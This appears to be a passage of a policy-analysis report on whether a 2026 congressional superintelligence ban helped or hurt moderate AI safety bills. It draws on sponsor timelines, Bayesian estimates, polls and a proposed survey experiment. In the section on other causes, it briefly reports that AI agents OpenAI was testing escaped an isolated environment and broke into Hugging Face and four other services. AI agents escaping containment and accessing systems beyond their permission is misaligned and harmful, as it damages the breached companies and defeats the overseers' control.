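Later that day Cruz blocked a different moderate bill. The bill, from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place and report incidents. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a vote unless a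 senator objects, so Cruz's objection does not show how many senators were opposed.

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said federal standards must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China. He would probably have made the same objections without the ban, because Senate negotiators were already discussing a role for the courts by 11 September and, according to Roll Call, he had favoured overriding state laws for two years. His complaint about a powerful agency applies even more strongly to the ban's proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could be cited as evidence of an association effect.

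Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to mentioning the ban. On 15 September he said "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge to China. If he had Sanders's bill in mind, he was treating a general demand for regulation as a demand to halt AI, which is how an association effect would work.

The context suggests Johnson was mainly answering the companies. Just before that sentence, he said AI firms could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to. Three days earlier Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay urging a slower pace. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 13 September, Johnson had also used the China argument against any hurried attempt to regulate AI, according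 to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. His objection therefore applied to moderate bills whether or not anyone had proposed a ban.

The clearest example of someone contrasting their position with the ban came from outside Congress. When the bill's text appeared, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. A ban lets a group like his present itself as moderate. If a senator had then used the same argument for a particular bill, that would be evidence that the ban affected legislation, but none of the negotiators' reported statements makes that argument.

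Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a good opportunity to make that argument on 15 September but made a different one. She was speaking at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington, where Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, also appeared. Roll Call reports that she said her bill should "just be the start". She praised it for making the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety, where the public could see the work, instead of national security agencies.

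That message may well have suited people who want strict rules, but it was the opposite of the approach McCammon and colleagues found useful in Texas, where moderates publicly separated themselves from radicals. "Just the start" would not have reassured a Republican who worried that audits would lead to a ban. If the ban bill did harm the FRONTIER Act by association, the Act's sponsors could have reduced the harm by plainly stating the limits of their own bill.

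### Who sponsored each bill, and when

The ban had few open supporters in Congress. The sponsors' 23 September release, as reprinted by Orlando Advocate, names only Sanders and Casar, two of the 535 voting members. The moderate bills also had few sponsors, but some had sponsors from both parties.

| Bill | Sponsors | Parties | When they signed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders, Casar | Independent, Democratic | 3 September 2026 |
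| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members | Republican and Democratic | 23 July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Democratic, Republican | 23 July 2026 |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner, Brian Schatz | Democratic | By 29 September 2026 |

All six original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act signed on six weeks before the ban was announced, so the ban cannot have attracted them. Congress records the date each cosponsor joins, so any later additions would be easy to identify. Linking a later signature to the ban would still require an explanation from the member, since several other events could have led the member to sign.

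The ban bill also had little time to affect the House. As WLRN reported, members had only the week of 14 September for legislative work before a break that lasted until after the midterm elections, so an unchanged sponsor list at the end of September would be weak evidence that the ban bill had no effect.

The ban bill did not visibly displace the FRONTIER Act among Democratic leaders. On 14 September the House minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, according to Roll Call. This helped the bill because its preemption clause had made it unpopular with some Democrats. Jeffries may have preferred the FRONTIER Act to the ban, or he may have chosen it because it had existed since July and had a Republican sponsor.

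Sponsor lists also omit support outside Congress. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, embraced Sanders's proposal on television on 13 September, CBS News reports. Sanders and Casar sought this kind of support. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives regarded the ban as a top priority for potential presidential candidates as well as for Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors wanted it to be a leading Democratic priority if the party won both chambers. Any effect on candidates' platforms would appear after September, possibly not until the 2028 campaign.

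### Other causes in the same weeks

The introduction of the ban bill was one of several events that could have changed the prospects of moderate bills. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the agents had also reached four other services. Sanders's office cited the break-in, among other incidents, in support of the ban, and Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited it in support of their much milder Stop Rogue AI Act.

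Obernolte and Trahan had released their discussion draft before the break-in, so the break-in did not give them the idea. It could still have made colleagues more willing to listen to them.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in the same week as the report of momentum in the Senate. He said he left partly because AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Reuters reported that alarm about AI grew after his statement. Axios notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the ban. A comparison of the Senate talks on 2 September with those on 10 September therefore measures the combined effect of the ban, the resignation and the Astra release.

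Companies' changing positions are equally hard to attribute to the ban. On 9 September, six days after the ban was announced, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI had taken much the same position in June, so the report is weak evidence that the company was accepting a mild law to avoid a harsh one. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was visiting congressional offices in June with recommendations that included mandatory review of models. OpenAI also wanted Congress to build on existing state laws, including a relatively strong one in Illinois. Altman met Sanders during those visits, three months before the ban was announced.

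Sanders had been asking for some form of halt since at least the spring. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from his office, described his March bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Companies that feared a pause already had that bill to worry about, so the September announcement may have added little to the threat.

Trump's opposition explains the stall better than it explains the brief momentum before it. On 14 September he said existing powers were adequate to regulate AI companies, and Reuters took this to suggest he would not sign a bill with new rules. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Senators therefore had less reason to make painful compromises on a bill that probably would not become law even if it passed.

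Trump aimed his statement that day at the executives who had called for regulation. Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes him as leading the opposition to their calls and Johnson as largely deferring to him. On 22 September, a day before the ban's text appeared, Trump said at the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". That remark conflicts directly with the ban, but he had already shown his resistance to binding rules in June, when his order made sharing new models with the government voluntary.

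Legislators had also doubted for months that there was enough time to pass an AI bill. Asked in early June whether Congress could pass one that year, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, replied, "It's June." Semafor reported that many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the result. By 16 September, the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold that an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the lame-duck session as well. He was seeking unanimous consent for a narrower measure, a "kill switch" that companies would control themselves.

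The dispute over state laws was even older, and it alone could have stopped the talks. Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws failed in 2025 because members of both parties defended the states, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). In January 2026 Obernolte was already seeking a compromise with a "federal lane" and a "state lane". Cantwell said in September that she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, while Cruz insisted that a federal bill address state laws.

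In mid-September, Roll Call found no AI safety bill with enough support to advance, whether it relied on audits, tests or shutdown mechanisms. If association with the ban had been the main problem, the bills most like it should have done worst. The Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models, had been stuck in committee since September 2025, almost a year before the ban bill. A common obstacle, such as the president or the calendar, fits this pattern better, although no bill moved far enough for a real comparison.

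The voluntary accord of 29 September probably reduced the pressure for legislation further. Trump and the executives signed a document stating that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's steps into law. Johnson praised the companies' principles but did not commit to any bill. When Johnson said on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, the companies also faced Warner's plans, the Senate talks and the FRONTIER Act. Any of these was a more realistic threat than a ban with two sponsors, although fear of a ban could in theory have led companies to sign.

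### How much the September stall can reveal

Bayes' rule gives a way to judge how much the stall should change anyone's mind about the ban. It multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the probability of the observed event if that explanation were true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

updated probability = (initial probability × probability of a stall under that explanation) / total probability of a stall

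The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the ban bill helped the Senate bill, a 60% chance that it made no difference and a 20% chance that it did harm. The starting probability of no difference is high because, in the experiments, radical demands barely changed support for moderates.

Given the president's opposition and the short calendar, suppose a stall by 29 September had a 90% chance if the ban helped, 93% if it made no difference and 96% if it did harm. The total probability of a stall is then:

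0.20 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.93 + 0.20 × 0.96 = 0.93

Taking the stall into account raises the estimated probability of harm by less than one percentage point, from 20% to about 21% (0.20 × 0.96 / 0.93). The table compares this with a hypothetical September in which the president was neutral and Congress had months left to work.

| Effect of the ban | Initial belief | Chance of a stall, actual conditions | Updated belief | Chance of a stall, neutral president and more time | Updated belief |
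|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 20% | 90% | 19% | 40% | 13% |
| No difference | 60% | 93% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Harmed | 20% | 96% | 21% | 80% | 27% |

In the imaginary case, the stall is twice as likely if the ban bill did harm as if it helped, so it is moderately good evidence of harm. Under the actual conditions, the two probabilities are almost equal, so the stall provides almost no evidence. A reader could change all three probabilities and reach the same conclusion, as long as the differences between them stayed about the same.

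Some readers might think 93% is too high because of the 10 September report of momentum. Using 60%, 70% and 80% instead raises the probability of harm only to 23%. To get a large change, they would have to assume that the ban greatly affected the bill's chances despite everything else, which is the claim being tested.

The opposite outcome would have been more informative because it was less expected. If senators had overcome these obstacles and moved the bill forward in September, the probability that the ban helped would have risen from 20% to 29% under the first set of numbers, and the probability that it did harm would have fallen to 11%. This would still not have proved that the ban was responsible for the bill's progress.

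Negotiators' statements can be more useful evidence than the outcome. Suppose a negotiator had a 30% chance of publicly blaming the ban if it had done harm, and a 5% chance if it had not, because some senators might use it as an excuse. One such statement would raise the initial 20% probability of harm to 60%. Its absence would lower that probability only to about 16%, since even a harmful ban would probably go unmentioned. The silence of Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar is therefore slight evidence against harm. Silence also slightly weakens the case that the ban helped, because supporters who had gained from the contrast had some reason to mention it.

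### After the midterms

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of the Senate from January 2027 and made AI legislation more likely to get committee time. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Democratic senators were debating their first steps, which could include rules for data centres, safety standards and more monitoring and research. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a special committee on AI and listed robust third-party evaluation among his priorities. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, promised comprehensive legislation on AI's risks to security, workers and consumers.

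These plans resemble the moderate bills much more than the ban. A contrast effect might explain this, if Democrats chose outside evaluation because it looks reasonable next to a ban. But Warner and Schatz were already seeking mandatory standards in September, and neither Hickenlooper nor Schumer's spokeswoman compared their plans with the ban in the remarks that WFTV reports. Sanders, who expects to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, said only that Congress must make AI a priority however it organises the work. Cruz hoped that the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress.

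On 30 November Amodei published an outline for federal legislation that went well beyond transparency. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report in Greek, list its five principles:

- Developers would assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
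- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would carry out mandatory tests, and the government could block unsafe models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to that of employees.
- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
- The government could stop the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

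Amodei's outline blurs the line between moderate and maximalist proposals. A power to stop training would count as maximalist on a strict reading of the definition used here, although Amodei would let development continue if safeguards kept pace. In 2024 Anthropic asked California legislators to limit pre-harm enforcement, but two years later Amodei, its chief executive, asked Congress for a power to intervene before a model was trained.

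The change looks in some ways like a company accepting a milder law to avoid a harsher one. The Democrats' victory had made strict legislation a little more plausible, although Trump could still veto it. A wish to preempt state laws does not easily explain the change, because InfoCom reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He would also keep companies liable for the harm they cause even when they follow the new rules. Both positions would place some burden on Anthropic.

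Amodei gave a different explanation, writing that development must slow down enough for safety work to keep pace, an argument he had first made on 12 September. He also called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. This separates his outline from proposals like the ban, but the passage Common Dreams quotes does not mention the bill. By writing "I continue to think", he presented his rejection of a pause as a view he already held.

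A company that has already adopted a safeguard also benefits when the law requires competitors to adopt it too. Anthropic already had outside evaluators working within the company and planned to try a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one it proposed for the law. It had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that one company's retreat from voluntary commitments could endanger the public. That risk gives him a reason to want binding rules whether or not anyone in Congress wants a ban.

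Casar replied the same evening that "Blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, pointing to his bill with Sanders. This was the most direct comparison between the ban and a milder proposal since September, and it came from the radical side. Republicans might find Amodei's outline more acceptable because the ban's sponsor considers it inadequate, while progressive Democrats might decide to hold out for more. Congress held no vote on the outline that could show which reaction was stronger.

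TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders called AI a national emergency in a December speech and said he would revive the ban when the new Congress met in January. Bills that have not become law expire with the old Congress, so Obernolte and Trahan would also have to reintroduce theirs. Their new sponsor list would be more informative than the one from July 2026, because everyone on it would have signed knowing about the ban. If an original sponsor refused to return and gave the ban as the reason, that would be better evidence that the ban hurt the bill than the September stall is. If a Republican joined and described the bill as the alternative to a ban, that would be similarly good evidence that the ban helped.

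## What polls show and how a survey experiment could test the effect

Most Americans wanted rules for AI both before and after Sanders and Casar announced their ban. No published poll appears to show whether the ban bill changed support for moderate bills, because that would require comparing people who had read about the ban with similar people who had not. A survey experiment could make this comparison with about 2,200 people in each group. It would measure only the public's reaction, though, and legislators may react differently.

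### Support for AI rules

Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. That August the Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, reported that majorities in both parties favoured five proposals for regulating AI then before Congress. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation but still backed the proposals.

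Polls in 2026 gave similar or somewhat lower figures. When Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May, 77% called federal regulation of AI extremely or very urgent. In a September poll, nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. The National Law Review cites an October survey by an unnamed pollster in which 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation. Someone can want rules to exist without wanting more of them, so the gap between Gallup's 80% and this 66% is not evidence of a decline.

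On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, ran the most useful poll for comparing a ban with milder rules. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a sample of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels and a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents chose between two approaches at a time. The table shows the percentage choosing each, with party figures from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

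| Choice offered | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| Guardrails or ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |

In both parties, guardrails had more support than a ban, and a ban had more support than no regulation. But neither the guardrails option nor the ban option closely matches the bills in Congress. The guardrails option would make companies adopt safety measures against extreme risks, such as models that help build biological weapons, whereas a transparency bill mainly requires disclosure. The ban option would prohibit more powerful systems "for the time being", until research showed they would be safe, but Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence is permanent.

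In the first and third rows, guardrails won 78% against no regulation and 66% against a ban. This difference is not evidence that a ban harms milder rules, because it can arise without anyone changing their mind. A person who ranks a ban first, guardrails second and no regulation last would choose guardrails over no regulation, but the ban over guardrails. To measure a flank effect, a pollster would have to ask for people's opinion of the guardrails alone, and vary whether they had just read about a ban.

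The same caution applies to the institute's questions on local data centres. Respondents preferred a ban to data centres without AI rules by 57% to 21%, but preferred data centres with guardrails to a ban by 47% to 38%. This shows that many supporters of a ban would accept data centres with guardrails, but not that the option of a ban made guardrails more attractive.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption of state laws is much less popular. Only 16% of the institute's respondents would stop states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states act until Congress passes a law and 20% would let them set their own rules. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, commissioned a poll of 637 likely voters in Trahan's Massachusetts district. The group reported that large majorities opposed her efforts with Obernolte, which it described as weakening existing state laws. It has an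 interest in describing them that way, but opponents of the bill can use the same description. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report, published after the midterms, that Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws. If support for the new version is higher, the change to preemption would be a more obvious explanation than contrast with a ban.

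### How wording changes support for a ban

Support for stopping advanced AI ranges from 21% to 82% depending on the question. Three polls from September 2026 add to the institute's results. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, released on 9 September. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* covers a Politico poll published a week later. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of the month.

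| Pollster, 2026 | What respondents judged | For the restriction | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% | 8% |
| Data for Progress, September | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Bryson Gillette, September | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% | – |
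| Politico, September | Pausing more advanced models, or continuing | 48% | 31% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or guardrails | 21% | 66% |

The highest figure comes from an agree-or-disagree question that mentions no cost and no alternative. Such questions tend to produce high agreement, partly because some respondents agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. The lowest comes from the only question that offered a moderate regulatory option. How a poll defines the technology also affects the answers. Bryson Gillette described superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including persuasion and strategy, which may sound more alarming than "more advanced AI models".

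Sanders can therefore fairly claim that most voters supported his bill in a poll, and an opponent that most voters preferred guardrails to a ban. Neither result shows whether the ban bill will help or hurt a moderate legislator's bill. In the Data for Progress poll, 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported the ban, so voters may not think less of a transparency bill if they link it with the ban. But support for the ban could fall once opponents campaign against it.

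### Before and after 3 September

No pollster appears to have published results for the same question, put to the same kind of sample, from shortly before and shortly after Sanders and Casar announced the ban on 3 September. Polls by different firms are a poor substitute. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported on 16 September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, an Associated Press–NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The first poll sampled voters and the second sampled all adults, so the 14-point gap may not reflect any change in opinion. Both results also appeared after the announcement.

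Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a possible predecessor to the firm's September poll, reports interviews with 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. But the later poll covered only registered voters, and new models and security incidents emerged in the year between the two.

A panel, in which researchers interview the same people repeatedly, avoids differences between samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, 1,241 of whom had also answered between 17 February and 20 March. The second round ended too early to measure any reaction to the superintelligence ban, but Sanders introduced another maximalist draft, his data centre moratorium, between the two rounds, on 25 March.

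Between the rounds, opposition to new local data centres rose 12 points to 61%, while broader views of AI stayed stable, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. The panel cannot separate the influence of Sanders's moratorium bill on this rise from that of other events, because protesters were also rallying against data centres in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones. The stable views of AI are a little more informative, because they suggest that a campaign against data centres can grow quickly without changing how people see AI in general. That makes a large spillover from the moratorium to safety bills less likely.

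Even a perfectly timed panel around 3 September would have the same weakness, because so much other AI news came out around the time of the announcement. Researchers could compare people who heard about the ban with people who did not, but those who follow political news closely differ from other voters in many ways.

### Little room to gain, and a gap between voters and politicians

A positive flank effect is hard to detect when support is already high. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 78% preferred guardrails to no regulation, which leaves 22% to persuade. If contrast with a ban won over one in ten of that 22%, support would rise by only 2.2 points. If association with a ban drove away one in ten existing supporters, support would fall by 7.8 points. A poll with a four-point margin of error could easily miss the gain but would probably detect the loss. At 66% support, the same rates would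 produce a gain of 3.4 points and a loss of 6.6.

A yes-or-no question also hides how strongly people feel. A supporter who moves from "somewhat" to "strongly" in favour does not change the percentage, but may be more likely to write to a representative. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A ban bill could matter by making more people care about an opinion they already hold.

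The midterm exit polls could be read as showing that this had happened by November. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report NBC News findings that 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their congressional vote, 33% called them a major factor, and 76% would oppose a new one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes large majorities against local construction.

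Jain's 6% and NBC's combined 56% differ mainly because the questions were different. A voter who has to pick two issues from a list will usually choose things like prices or health care, but can still call data centres a major factor when an interviewer asks about them directly. Lau and colleagues see an apparent mandate for Congress to deal with AI, which is reasonable if it means only that voters want action. People oppose data centres because of electricity prices and water use as well as AI, so the exit polls provide little evidence about demand for safety audits.

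If voters mostly agree already, politicians are probably the main obstacle to moderate bills. In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 potential Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Only one answered directly. Two months earlier, 82% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents agreed with a similar statement. Candidates have reasons for caution that survey respondents do not, because an answer commits them to a position and, in this case, to a rival's slogan.

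Senate rules and the presidential veto make it harder to turn public support into law. The National Law Review notes that most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and that the president can veto what passes. Lau and colleagues say Democrats will have 56 seats. A rise in public support from 78% to 82% would not by itself win the other four votes, but pressure on Republicans might. Republicans have some reason to feel that pressure. In the Associated Press–NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats.

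### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to vary whether people read about an AI ban before they judge a transparency or audit bill. The AI Policy Institute says it used split-sample experiments to test different wordings, but most of its questions about oversight did not use split samples. Its main comparison covers eight questions, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) list about 1,007 respondents for six of the eight, so everyone answered those six. Their results show how one sample responded to several proposals, and each answer may have influenced the next.

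Two other studies randomly varied what people read about AI, although neither varied the proposed law. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which ran the Just Stop Oil surveys, published a trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about environmental harm made people most willing to act (100 on the study's index), and reading about human extinction made them least willing (14). If Americans react similarly, a ban that its sponsors justify by the danger to humanity may prompt less public action than its poll numbers suggest.

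Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 American and British participants to test whether stories about existential risk distract people from more immediate problems. The stories raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. This is mild evidence against the fear that a dramatic proposal crowds out modest ones, but people can be concerned about a problem without supporting a particular bill to address it.

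### A design that would test the effect

An experiment could randomly assign people to groups, give each group different material, and then ask everyone about the same moderate bill. Four groups are enough to distinguish between the main possibilities.

| Group | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| A. Moderate bill alone | An unrelated bill, such as one on road repairs | The moderate bill |
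| B. After the ban | The ban bill | The moderate bill |
| C. After the ban, with a link | The ban bill | The moderate bill and an opponent's statement that it is a first step towards the ban |
| D. Attack without the ban | The unrelated bill | The moderate bill and an opponent's statement that it is a first step towards government control of AI |

The unrelated bill keeps reading time about equal and avoids introducing a second AI proposal. Participants would then rate their support for the moderate bill on a seven-point scale, say whether it goes too far or not far enough, and say how important the issue is to them. The second question matters because contrast with the maximalist bill could make the moderate one look acceptable to sceptics and inadequate to people who want strict rules.

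The difference between groups B and A estimates the effect of reading about the ban when nobody attacks the moderate bill. The difference between C and D estimates the ban's effect when opponents do attack the bill. They would attack a moderate bill even if no ban existed, so the fair comparison is between an attack that uses the ban and one that cannot. Suppose support were 66% in group A, 69% in B, 61% in C and 63% in D. The ban would raise support by three points without an attack and lower it by two with one. Comparing C with A would suggest a loss of five points, but three of those would come from an attack that opponents could have made without the ban.

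Researchers should also run groups A, B and C with a two-week delay between the first text and the second. Simpson and colleagues suspect that contrast weakens and association grows over time. Each delayed group needs its own comparison group because other news will come out during those two weeks.

The texts shown to respondents should be accurate and plainly worded. Most of the ban's description could come from the summary Sanders and Casar published, with the definition of superintelligence updated to match the finished bill. The moderate text should describe one fixed version of Trahan's bill, because the bill was already changing in November. It should leave out preemption, which could lower support for reasons unrelated to the ban.

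Naming Sanders would make the test more realistic, but participants might react to him rather than to the proposal. The researchers could include his name in a random half of the ban texts. If support for the moderate bill differed between the two versions, at least some of the flank effect would depend on the sponsor, and a ban proposed by another politician could have a different effect.

Many participants will already know about the ban. For them, the first text is a reminder, and group A does not represent a world without the bill. Researchers could ask about prior knowledge at the end and analyze separately the people who had never heard of the ban. Studying a new draft before its publication would come closer to the counterfactual and would be more useful to a group still deciding whether to release it.

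### How many people it needs

The required sample depends on the smallest change that researchers want to detect. For a percentage that moves from p₁ to p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The figure 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. Starting from the October figure of 66%, a four-point rise requires:

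7.84 × (0.2244 + 0.2100) / 0.0016 ≈ 2,130 people per group

Detecting a four-point fall, to 62%, requires about 2,250 people per group, so 2,200 is a reasonable target when the direction of the effect is unknown. The four immediate groups would need 8,800 people. In the Just Stop Oil study, 81% of the first sample answered the second survey, so each delayed group should start with about 2,700 people to end with 2,200. With three delayed groups, the whole experiment would recruit roughly 16,900 people. Running only groups A, B and C without a delay would require 6,600, but it would measure reactions only among people who encounter both bills within a few minutes.

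The experiment may need more than 2,200 people per group. Weighting a sample to match the population makes estimates less precise, and the Annenberg panel's design effect of 1.67 would raise the requirement to almost 3,700 per group. Tests within one party also have less power. If a third of each group were Republicans, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more among them. Detecting a four-point difference between the effects in two equally large parties would take about four times the original sample.

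Asking participants about AI regulation before they read anything could allow a smaller sample. If these first answers correlated at 0.6 with the later ones, adjusting for them would cut the required sample by 36%, to about 1,400 per group. But people like to appear consistent, so answering once could make them less likely to give a different answer later. Researchers could limit this by asking the first questions a week before the experiment.

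A four-point threshold is still large compared with existing estimates. In the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues, a radical agenda raised support for moderates by about 0.02 standard deviations. At 66% support, that would equal slightly less than one percentage point, and detecting it would take about 39,000 people per group. A study with 2,200 per group would probably not detect an effect that small, but its 95% confidence interval would extend only about 2.8 points either side of the estimate. An estimate near zero would therefore rule out the large gains and losses that people on both sides sometimes claim.

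### From the public to legislators

A survey result from the public would apply only partly to Congress. Most survey participants have no earlier position on the moderate bill, so reading one paragraph can influence them. Legislators and their staff have party leaders, donors, lobbyists and past votes to consider, and they may have known the bill's sponsor for years. They also judge whether a bill can pass. A senator could find an audit bill reasonable compared with a ban and still refuse to spend time on it because the president will not sign it.

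Legislators may react more strongly than the public in some ways. An aide who has read both bills can see specific similarities, such as a power to halt a model, that a short survey description leaves out. A legislator may also take the ban as a sign of what primary voters will soon demand. The experiment would not capture these reactions, or the bargaining in which a company accepts audits to avoid something worse, since ordinary participants have no part in that bargaining.

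Experiments on legislators are possible but would be much less precise. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators. If one in ten answered a survey, dividing them into two groups would put about 370 people in each, enough to detect a change of about ten points. Legislators often pass surveys to their staff, so researchers should record who answered. Staff answers could still be useful, since staff write many of the recommendations that legislators follow.

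An advocacy group could instead run a trial during its normal lobbying. It would give every congressional office an accurate briefing on the moderate bill, include a comparison to the ban in a random half of the briefings, and record which members became cosponsors. With 535 voting members, and assuming that 10% would cosponsor anyway, the trial could reliably detect an increase only if the comparison raised that share to about 18%. Offices also talk to one another, which would make the difference between the groups harder to detect. Because every office could already know about the ban, the trial would test how to present a moderate bill now that the ban exists.

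## How the press and opponents connected the drafts to the moderate bills

Opponents of SB 1047 were already describing it as a licensing scheme before the Center for AI Policy published its model bill. At least one critic later used the model bill against SB 1047. To find out how often critics did this, researchers would need to count coverage under fixed rules, because a few selected articles can illustrate almost any pattern.

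### How to code coverage

The sample should contain every article about the moderate bill published by a fixed list of outlets between fixed dates. Searching for the maximalist draft instead would miss the articles that don't mention it, which may be far more numerous. For the FRONTIER Act, the list could include the Associated Press, Reuters, Roll Call, Semafor and several opinion sites of the left and right. The Act had been public for 42 days when Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September 2026, so a researcher could compare coverage from 23 July to 2 September with coverage from 3 September to 14 October.

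For each article, coders would record:

- whether a maximalist draft appears, and which one;
- whether anyone contrasts it with the moderate bill or merges the two;
- who makes that connection, such as a reporter, a sponsor or an opponent;
- whether anyone calls the moderate bill a licence, a ban, a pause or a halt.

A speaker contrasts a maximalist draft with a moderate bill by presenting the moderate bill as milder or better, and merges them by attributing the same aim, effect or backers to both. Coders would mark an article as "listed" if it reports both without comparing them. The last item on the list is worth recording even for articles published before the draft, because it shows which labels opponents were already using.

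Many outlets reprint the same Associated Press report. Coders should judge its content once but count the reprints separately, since they affect how many people could have read it.

Two people should independently code a random fifth of the articles, plus every article in which a keyword search finds the draft. They should then report how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

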